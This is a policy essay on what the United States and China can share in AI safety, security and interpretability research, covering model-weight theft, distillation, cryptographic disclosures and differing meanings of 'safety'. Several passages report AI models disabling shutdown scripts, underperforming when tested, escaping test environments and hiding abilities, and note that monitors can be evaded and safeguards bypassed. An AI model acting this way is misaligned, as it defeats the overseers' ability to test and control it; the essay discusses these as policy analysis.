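The 2023 debate was about whether publishing interpretability research would help capabilities researchers more than safety researchers. Its organisers recommended publishing most work widely, but showing work that could greatly advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations first. They also warned that a sixth, more important publication could cause harm even if the first five had not.

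Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of secrecy, wanted a large community of researchers who would share results with each other, keep them from outsiders, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Another contributor thought that people who understood models well enough to detect deception reliably would probably also know how to make them far more capable. On this view, interpretability research had done little harm so far only because it had achieved little.

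Nanda accepted that better interpretability would help both safety and capability, but strongly opposed secrecy because the field was still weak and needed many more researchers who could build on one another's work. Stephen Casper, a researcher who writes about AI safety, noted that methods for making models easier to understand often made them less capable. He added that if work was too dangerous to publish, it might be better not to do it.

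A participant in the discussion of H3 argued that new knowledge would mostly serve capability research, because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and more people work on it. Another replied that if there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may add little, while the first workable solution to an alignment problem could be extremely valuable. The reply is stronger for research aimed at a specific safety problem, such as detecting deception, than for a general theory of how Transformers work, which could help model designers in unexpected ways.

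None of this settles what the United States should share with China. Soares' trusted community would still have to decide whether to admit safety researchers who work for Chinese developers.

Leading American laboratories now publish many of their methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the code for their translation tool and versions trained for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. They released its code and an online demonstration that uses Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese researchers can therefore use American interpretability tools on Chinese models without any agreement between the two governments.

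### Will laboratories share less as the tools improve?

Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to explain neural networks completely. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was working better. Anthropic now uses these translation tools as the basis of monitors for models in everyday use, though the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

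Developers have good reason to keep working monitors secret, because someone who knew exactly which internal signals a monitor detects could search for requests that avoid them. Sharing the translation tool poses a more basic problem, because both of its parts start as copies of the model under study. If Anthropic gave a rival the version for Claude, it would be handing over altered copies of Claude's weights.

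But Anthropic has published methods despite their usefulness. It used the translation tool in the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and then released the code. A Chinese developer can train its own version on its own model without access to Claude's internals. The new focus may also make some research easier to share, because a method for detecting concealed aims is less likely to lead to a cheaper model design than a general theory of attention is.

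Lindsey also sees a growing need to explain publicly why models misbehave, and Anthropic has published investigations of several incidents. Laboratories may therefore continue to share general methods and explanations while keeping the monitors for their best models private. Commercial competition could lead them to share less, particularly if interpretability starts to give one company much better training methods than the others.

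### What to share and what to hold back

Interpretability tools built and tested on open-weight models are the easiest to share. Anyone can check them without access to a secret model, and a Chinese company can use them to look for hidden aims in models. Officials should still examine tools for editing models more carefully than tools for reading them, especially if the edits could remove safeguards that nobody has yet managed to remove.

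Theory is harder to judge because its uses may appear years later. An explanation of how models represent dishonesty has an obvious safety use and would probably not help a competitor much. A finding that shows how to replace a compute-intensive part of a Transformer could save a great deal of computing, which would matter most to companies with few chips. Governments have little reason to restrict theory that is already public, but a company with an unpublished finding of this kind would have good reason to keep it secret.

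Findings about a secret model need the most caution. Suppose Anthropic discovered that one of its models recognised tests and concealed dangerous abilities during them. A full report might reveal what the model could do, how Anthropic had trained it, and which signals its monitors missed. Anthropic could instead warn Chinese developers that this kind of model may hide its abilities, and point them to a published tool so they could check their own models without learning how Anthropic's works.

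## Why are weight security and cyber defence research held back?

Anthropic could warn Chinese developers that a model may hide its abilities, and it would not need to explain how its own model works. Researchers who protect model weights from theft and computer networks from attack find it harder to leave out the details, because their advice often depends on them. Their research does reasonably well on two of the three tests, because it usually adds little to AI capability and every country wants to stop criminal hackers. It does badly on the third, relative power, because a rival that understands a country's defences has a better chance of getting past them. Sharing it could also expose sensitive information, a risk that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

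### How defensive research helps attackers

An American laboratory might have a model whose weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and an alarm that sounds if anyone copies more than 50 gigabytes out of the network in a day. A Chinese company that learned about this defence could set up the same alarm. But a spy who knew the limit could copy 40 gigabytes a day and have the whole model in 25 days. The laboratory could share the idea and keep the limit secret, though a thief who knew about the alarm would still know to copy slowly.

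The rival that receives security advice may also be the state most likely to steal model weights. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI warned that a China-linked hacking group called QTFY was targeting military and critical infrastructure (NSA, 2026). The NSA protects sensitive American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so Chinese officials have just as much reason to be careful about what they tell Americans.

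Attackers and defenders also look for flaws in the same way. A researcher or an AI model reads a program's code and tries inputs that the programmer didn't expect, to see whether the program misbehaves. A defender then has to write a patch that removes the flaw and get everyone to install it, while an attacker only needs to find one important computer without the patch. Zhang Qiaosheng, a scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory, compared AI that finds flaws to a stronger spear that helps people build a stronger shield (王, 2026, *AI破解“抗量子密码” 网络安全何以保障*).

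AI has made hacking tools much more powerful. Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. It would make little sense to restrict such a model and then give a rival the methods that made it good at hacking.

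### Who might steal a model?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), proposed five levels of security for AI laboratories. Each level describes the strongest kind of attack that a laboratory at that level should usually be able to stop. The report also listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and exploiting flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about.

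| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

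Both countries want to stop the attackers in the first three rows, while the last two rows describe what the countries might do to each other. Much of the advice for stopping amateurs and criminals, such as keeping few copies of the weights and letting few people reach them, is widely known. Advice on stopping a leading state is more sensitive because it may reveal what a rival knows about that state's methods.

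The resources in the table date from 2024, and AI has since made attacks cheaper. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. If AI agents can do most of the work of ten professionals, a small gang may be able to carry out an attack that once required a syndicate. A laboratory that reached level 3 in 2024 and has not changed since would now be less safe than its level suggests.

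Outsiders can't easily tell how secure the leading laboratories are. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 that were meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had tightened security around their most capable models, but they gave no level on RAND's scale and didn't say what they had changed. Withholding these details protects them from spies, but it also prevents Chinese officials and the American public from judging whether the changes are enough.

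### Copying a model without stealing it

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. Each request can look like one from an ordinary customer.

American accusations grew more detailed during 2026. Early in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had copied their models on a large scale. In April, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

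In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American cybersecurity agency) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies already accused. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 the six firms had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the advisory, proxy networks called "transfer stations" hid where requests came from, and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies also said that the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying.

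China called the September accusation groundless, so the two governments disagree about the basic facts. They could also disagree about what counts as theft. The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its scale, the evasion of regional limits and breaches of companies' terms of use. In ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*, a commentator named Qian observed that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

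The dispute makes research on detecting copying a poor candidate for exchange. The American agencies say Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of countermeasures. A detailed account of a new countermeasure would show them what to look for. Yet the agencies put no restrictions on sharing their own advisory, which includes recommended defences. Presumably they decided that helping many American companies recognise the general pattern was worth letting the accused companies read the advisory too.

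Both countries could also share a safety concern, because copying a model's skills doesn't guarantee copying its safeguards. Kratsios said these distillation campaigns can strip out guardrails. Researchers could publish ways to add safeguards to a distilled model without revealing how to catch the company that made it.

### The cryptography discovery of December 2026

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. In 王's example of RSA, a widely used method, it is easy to multiply 17 by 23 and get 391, but harder to work out which two primes produced 391. With primes hundreds of digits long, ordinary computers can't do this in any practical amount of time. A large quantum computer could, so governments have begun moving to "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

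Anthropic had already published some weaknesses its models found. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum cryptography, an attack that would require a quantum computer that doesn't yet exist. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), Anthropic had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government.

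Another discovery remained secret. On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography "currently in use". The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The same day, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle jointly urged everyone to switch "as soon as possible" (Alspach, 2026, *Tech Giants Back Push To 'Accelerate' Post-Quantum Encryption Shift*).

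In their statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They didn't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute, and were unrelated to the attack Anthropic had published in November. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They planned to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years later.

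Some others knew more than the public. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the centre had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. He called it new and valid but didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, also wrote "we were briefed on something" in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI didn't mention telling any government except the American one.

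The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries. Neither they nor the government said whether the weaknesses only made some cryptography less secure or broke it completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Without these details, people spread rumours that banks might be vulnerable within days. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell to a two-year low on 3 December, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026).

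The secrecy drew criticism in China too. 胡 (2026), in *在密码安全的岔路口，别让AI“误入歧途”*, blamed the American approach for many of the rumours. The article cited Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who wanted the companies to publish the results as normal open science unless they were too dangerous, instead of hinting at them. But 胡 accepted that revealing a discovery that could break existing encryption could cause panic and help criminals.

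### What could China be told, and when?

China already has the most useful part of the warning, since its engineers can read the public advice and replace old cryptography. But they may not want to use the American replacements. China is choosing its own post-quantum standards from 119 proposals. Wang Anyu of Tsinghua University told Chinese state television that Anthropic's November result had exposed a hidden risk in the structure of the main American standards.

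Naming the weak algorithms would help Chinese engineers decide what to replace first. It would also show Chinese codebreakers where to look, and knowing that a weakness exists would help them avoid many dead ends. If Washington told only Beijing, Chinese intelligence could use the secret against every country that still didn't know it. A public announcement would help attackers too, but it would let everyone start defending themselves at the same time.

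Chinese officials could make the same complaint about the current arrangement, because American and British agencies know about a weakness that Chinese defenders don't. Chinese officials can't tell whether the US government is keeping the details secret to protect the internet or to read Chinese messages.

With an ordinary software flaw, researchers can usually publish the details once most people have installed a patch. Encryption is harder because spies can record messages now and read them later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. If a system will use weak encryption for another *m* years, and its messages must stay secret for *s* years, an attack on that encryption must stay out of the wrong hands for:

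m + s years

Messages that must stay secret for ten years would need protection until 2037 if a company sent them with the old encryption just before switching in mid-2027. The British centre wants the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, so the last such messages they sent with the old encryption would need protection until 2040. American government agencies have until 2035 to finish switching, so theirs would need protection until 2045.

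Digital signatures are easier in this respect. A forged signature is useful to an attacker only while computers still accept that kind of signature, so publishing the attack would be much safer after everyone had switched to another kind. The public doesn't know whether the December weaknesses affect encryption, signatures or both.

The method is unlikely to stay secret until 2045. Two American companies found the weaknesses separately within months, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". If Chinese models are four to nine months behind American ones, secrecy might protect the two companies until they finish switching, but it probably wouldn't protect slower organisations. The four-to-nine-month gap is a rough estimate because unreleased American models may be further ahead.

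Secrecy also prevents outside mathematicians from checking that the new standards are unaffected. The United States could reasonably publicly name the weak algorithms once the most important systems have had time to switch, or sooner if somebody else seems to have found the weaknesses. The method should stay secret for longer, since it would help attackers much more than people who only need to know what to replace.

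### Security work that rivals can share

General standards are the easiest part of this work to share. RAND published its five security levels, so Chinese laboratories can already use them. The United States and China could agree that a model with certain dangerous abilities needs at least level 3 protection, and each laboratory could choose its own locks, alarms and staff checks. A thief could learn from such a standard what the laboratory is trying to stop, but not how the laboratory tries to stop it.

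Agreeing on a standard doesn't show that a laboratory meets it. One way to check would be to hire ten professionals to attack the laboratory for several months, matching the resources in the third row of RAND's table. The rival would see only whether the laboratory passed, and the laboratory could fix any problems privately before another attempt. A domestic team could run the test under rules both countries had agreed on, so no foreign tester would need to see the defences. The rival would still have to trust the team, and a pass would show only that these attackers had failed.

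Secure chips could provide another kind of evidence by signing a record that a model's weights were readable only inside the chip's protected memory, much as the sealed tests described earlier confirm which software is running. Inspectors wouldn't need a map of the network, but they would learn little about whether an employee could copy the weights before they reached the chip.

Rivals can also cooperate on flaws in software they both use. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them time to write a patch, and publishes the details once the patch is out. Both rivals benefit when a widely used open-source program becomes safer. The former American officials in Kimmel's survey were fairly hopeful about talks on this.

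Chinese researchers already do something similar with proposed cryptography. China published its 119 post-quantum proposals in September 2026 and invited researchers worldwide to test them. AsiaOne reported that researchers at universities in Finland and China compiled 556 security findings in the first two months. Chinese AI models helped find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical. Shanghai AI Laboratory found weaknesses in three other proposals or groups of proposals and notified their designers. Publishing was relatively safe because nobody yet depended on these systems.

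Disclosing a flaw is more delicate when people already use the software. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. An American who privately warns a Chinese company may therefore also be warning the Chinese government before a patch is ready. Chinese researchers have a similar reason to hesitate, since American companies told Washington about the cryptographic weaknesses before telling the public. Patching flaws as soon as possible after the private warning would help.

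Even a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Keeping the patch from a rival would leave its hospitals and power stations exposed without protecting anyone else, so it is better to install patches faster. Bengio and colleagues' research priorities include faster patching, AI tools that favour defenders, and shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents.

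### Is a rival's poor security a danger to everyone?

A state might have reason to go further and help a rival protect its weights. If criminals stole a powerful closed model from a Chinese laboratory, they could run it without the laboratory's monitoring. They could also copy it, so catching them might not remove the danger. The theft could harm Americans even if American laboratories had perfect security.

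The argument is strongest for models whose developers withhold the weights because of what the models can do. It is much weaker for the many Chinese models that anyone can download, because better security does little good if the company plans to publish the weights soon anyway.

Helping a Chinese laboratory protect its models also has a drawback for the United States, because the same defences might keep American intelligence agencies out. Some officials may value access to a rival's most advanced models more than protection against a possible theft by criminals. Even if the United States offered security software, a Chinese company might reject it for fear of a back door.

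The case for sharing defences against amateurs and criminals still looks good. General advice up to RAND's third level would make theft by non-state groups harder while revealing little about how the United States protects itself from China. The case for sharing specialised defences against states is weaker, although a state that steals weights could later lose them to criminals, as has already happened with American cyberweapons.

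AI could change this balance by giving criminal groups the hacking abilities that only states had in 2024. Stopping those groups would require the defences that governments now have most reason to keep secret. Withholding these defences from a rival would leave its most dangerous models open to more thieves, some of whom might use the stolen models against Americans.

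## Do both sides mean the same thing by AI safety?

American and Chinese officials could agree that criminals must not steal a dangerous model and still disagree about which models are dangerous. Both would worry about a model that helps terrorists make a virus, but a Chinese regulator would also worry about one that encourages separatism.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security. In AI, according to Sixth Tone, people use it for human control over AI systems, and also for cybersecurity and content security (keeping AI output within the state's legal and political limits). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that this ambiguity makes Chinese discussions of catastrophic risk harder to interpret.

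Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for the same Chinese word. China's main technical standard for generative AI gives its own English title as "Basic security requirements". Translators at Georgetown University chose "safety" because they thought the text was mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, but the first risk the standard lists is incitement to subvert state power.

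### What Chinese developers test for

According to Sheehan, Chinese regulators first wanted to keep generative AI from disrupting their existing controls on online information. The Interim Measures of August 2023 apply to public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Zhang and colleagues write that developers must register the models used in these services and pass a security assessment before release, which includes showing that the models uphold "core socialist values".

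The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks and suggests a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk. The last column below shows the totals of those minimums.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harming the national image | 400 |
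| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright or trade secrets | 100 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, physical or mental harm | 140 |
| Sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors in medical or financial services | 40 |

Lawyers at an American company would recognize much of this list. None of the 31 entries mentions weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, although those on terrorism and national security could cover advice on making weapons.

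The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks. This applies to the model's raw output, so a developer can't pass just by adding a filter to an unsafe model. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether and has to discuss it acceptably.

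China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write. The questions test whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Academic research and public art can count as terrorism or extremism. Ten of the 17 companies that pledged in December 2024 to test their models for safety also contributed to the standard, so a Western reader could easily have misunderstood what some of them meant by the pledge.

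### Weapons and loss of control enter the documents

Later Chinese documents cover much more. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 and China's computer emergency centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework also recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI.

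A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) described the problem in terms American safety researchers would recognise. It mentions a model that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately underperformed when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It also calls for research into common principles for dealing with catastrophic risks.

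Neither framework is binding. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use the newest version as a benchmark, and China has a record of turning such guidance into standards quickly. For now, developers have numerical targets for political content but only general advice about loss of control. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation mainly targets content and security harms rather than catastrophes. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to keep its priority, but they see the new material as an attempt to prepare for larger risks. They also point out that the Communist Party has its own reason to fear an AI system beyond human control, because the Party couldn't control it either.

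Version 3.0 also broadens *anquan* by listing countries' use of export controls to block others' development as a risk to AI supply chains. A Chinese delegation could therefore raise American chip restrictions in a safety dialogue and, by its own documents, still be on topic.

Geopolitechs reports that at talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans concentrated on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions. Some on the American side complained privately that the talks never seriously dealt with the risks of the most advanced models. In later unofficial meetings, Chinese participants still talked mostly about chips, model registration and content compliance, while the Americans talked mostly about catastrophic risk.

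### The same method can enforce either rule

The two meanings cause more than confusion because both kinds of safety use mostly the same technology. A developer who trains a model on human ratings can tell the raters to give low scores to advice on growing viruses or to criticism of the government, and the model learns to withhold either. RAND notes that the same method can teach a model to support freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology.

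Output filters work the same way. A second program reads each answer and blocks it if it resembles the examples the developer trained the program on, whether those are bomb recipes or accounts of a protest. Developers can also edit a model's features to suppress talk of a pathogen or a banned religious movement.

The two uses do differ in how reliable they need to be. The Chinese standard lets a model answer up to 5% of the questions it should refuse. Suppose a user words a forbidden request in ten different ways, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer. The chance that at least one works is:

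1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

A censor can tolerate occasional failures, since few people will try ten times and most users will still get the official line. But even one answer that explains how to make a pathogen may be too many, so safety researchers want safeguards that withstand persistent users. If they cut the failure rate to 0.1% per attempt, a user who tried ten times would succeed only about 1% of the time. That would protect much better against terrorists, but it would also block determined dissidents who can now get past the censor.

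### Is that a reason to refuse?

One position is that democracies should not share any technique that makes censorship work better. Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse* argues that China's definition of AI safety puts regime security above human wellbeing. It says democracies should resist the spread of such norms, for instance by refusing to buy politically filtered models. Withholding techniques would go further. According to China Media Project, some safety experts count AI's power to help authoritarian governments shape public opinion among the catastrophic risks. Anyone who agrees will see helping a censor as a safety failure in itself, which gains elsewhere might not justify.

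The opposite position is that China already controls what its models say, so sharing would add little harm. China Media Project's own test gives this some support. The organisation asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also promoted official ones. DeepSeek's answer came through an outside service, so it was probably shaped by the model's training rather than by a filter on DeepSeek's website.

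Three answers to one question are weak evidence, and Qwen3's reply shows that the control is uneven. The argument is convincing for methods that Chinese companies already use, such as training on human ratings. Withholding those methods would not make Chinese users freer and might make everyone less safe. The argument is much less convincing for a new method that cuts failures from 5% to 0.1%, because that method could help the censor as much as it improves safety. Some people would object even if the extra harm were tiny, because they don't want to take part in censorship at all.

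A third group would share only work tied to named physical harms, such as an epidemic or an AI system that disables its own shutdown. This limit addresses the worst misunderstandings, since nobody could present a test about Taiwan as a test for pathogens. Sheehan's rule of thumb needs a similar restriction, because it compares gains in safety with gains in capability and doesn't account for effects on free speech.

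Shared aims have to be named in physical, specific terms. The Chinese sample questions extend terrorism to works of art, so the two sides could agree on "preventing terrorism" and mean different things by it. "Preventing step-by-step help with growing a dangerous virus" leaves much less room for such a difference.

### Politics in the American meaning

Washington has also changed its vocabulary. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December, the international network of AI safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. In the prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), recent graduate Yaqi Li interprets the new wording as a change of policy. To Li, "safety" implies that everyone is vulnerable to the same risk, while "security" implies an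 advantage over somebody else.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) accepted that the change might be in name only, but warned of a dangerous narrowing of focus. Security usually involves an attacker, but an AI system can also fail badly without one.

Li's charge is partly fair. The American Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in international bodies, which treats AI as a contest. But the two countries can also share an interest in security, such as keeping criminals out of their hospitals' computers. The renamed American centre has done work of both kinds. It joined Britain in assessing Kimi K3's hacking abilities, a danger to everyone, while its estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag seems to be more about who is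 ahead.

The US government also has political demands. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not favour. That month's Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks.

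A Chinese official could fairly say that Washington, too, decides which political slant is a defect. A developer would use the same methods to satisfy either government. But China's demands reach much further. Its rules decide which models the public may use at all, while the American order covers only what federal agencies buy and leaves companies free to sell the public a model with any politics. Sheehan, who thinks Americans can learn from China's regulatory machinery, still says that many parts of it conflict with American values on free speech.

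### Naming the harm instead of the field

Researchers have tried two ways to work around disagreement over what "AI safety" means. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University publish a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions side by side. The glossary helps each side understand the other, but doesn't specify what to share. Scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 listed dangers instead of defining terms. China Focus reports that they agreed on five "red lines" for AI, including systems that copy themselves without human approval and systems that help develop weapons.

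Filtering training data shows how much a list of harms can cover. Before training, a developer can run every document through a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and remove those about making pathogens. Framework 2.0 recommends excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard already requires developers to filter all training data for "illegal and unhealthy information", a label that includes the political risks in the table. Chinese companies therefore already have filtering systems, which they use for censorship.

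Suppose the named harm is an engineered epidemic, and an American laboratory has filtered pathogen research out of a model's training data unusually well. It could share how much dangerous ability the filtering removed and how much ordinary biology the model kept. A censor would learn almost nothing from these results. The laboratory could also share the finished classifier, which recognises work on pathogens and is useless for finding political criticism, but a terrorist could use it to pick out the most useful papers.

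The recipe for building such an accurate classifier is harder to judge. Say that 100,000 of a billion documents are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones:

- dangerous documents removed: 95,000
- harmless documents removed: about 10 million

If the new recipe cuts false alarms to 0.01%, the developer loses only about 100,000 harmless documents. A censor who removes every text that resembles criticism of the government also loses a lot of history and news, which makes the model less useful and may cause it to fail the questions it is supposed to answer. A recipe for precise filtering would help the censor lose less of this text, even though the Americans shared it to prevent an epidemic.

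The list of harms therefore identifies which problem the two countries should work on, but not whether a method could also be used for something else. Officials could ask whether a developer can redirect the method just by swapping the training examples. Of the results, the finished classifier and the recipe, only the recipe can be redirected this way. If the recipe is new, the laboratory could hand over the classifier alone. The Chinese developer might suspect that the classifier removes more than pathogen research, but could check by reading a sample of the flagged documents before deleting anything.

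## How do legal rules and the form of exchange change the answer?

A laboratory that decides to share a classifier or a test still has to obey export law. American law usually lets a researcher post a safety method on the internet without permission, but emailing it privately to a colleague in Beijing may require a government licence.

### What American law leaves free

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian and dual-use technology, which can be information as well as machines. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the controls generally don't apply to published information or software, including anything on a website anyone can visit. They also don't apply to a draft that an author sends to a foreign co-author if the author intends to publish it. This makes it much easier for American and Chinese scientists to write papers together.

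Another exemption covers fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Researchers lose this exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. A professor's new interpretability method will therefore normally be exempt, but a company's secret method won't be until the company publishes it. Information that isn't exempt may still not need a licence, depending on what it is, where it is going and who will use it.

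Sharing information can count as an export even if the information never leaves the country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* includes giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a conversation can be enough. A laboratory in California might need a licence to let a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa join a meeting about a controlled method.

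Universities warn staff about several ways to lose the research exemption. According to University of California guidance, a project may need a licence if a non-disclosure agreement covers the exchange of controlled information. Berkeley Lab says the exemption also does not apply if researchers have accepted limits on the citizenship of their team. A group that agreed to exclude Chinese citizens as a precaution could therefore face stricter export rules than one that admitted everyone.

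Researchers also have to check their partners. University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* says the exemption doesn't cover research outside the United States or collaboration with organisations on the government's lists of prohibited parties. Companies must report some foreign investments to a government committee that reviews them for security risks. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such precautions may no longer be enough when a technology becomes more important to national security, as AI has.

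### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of its most advanced model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos, for cyber defence.

Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

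Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find some software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including China's Kimi K2.7. The 1982 National Academies panel would have asked whether the United States was the only source of this ability, and it clearly wasn't.

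Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models were back in use the next day, though only selected American organisations could use Mythos.

The order used "export" more broadly than usual. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that foreign customers could use the models but the weights never left the United States. The government already had a rule about weights, which covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations and exempted published ones (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, 2025), but Reddie says BIS isn't enforcing it.

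The order covered all foreign access, so a foreign researcher studying Fable's safeguards would have lost access along with everyone else. The order may also make companies more reluctant to share safety findings, since a report about one weakness led to two products being withdrawn from the market for almost three weeks.

### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. The executive order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because other companies saw what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at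 the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July.

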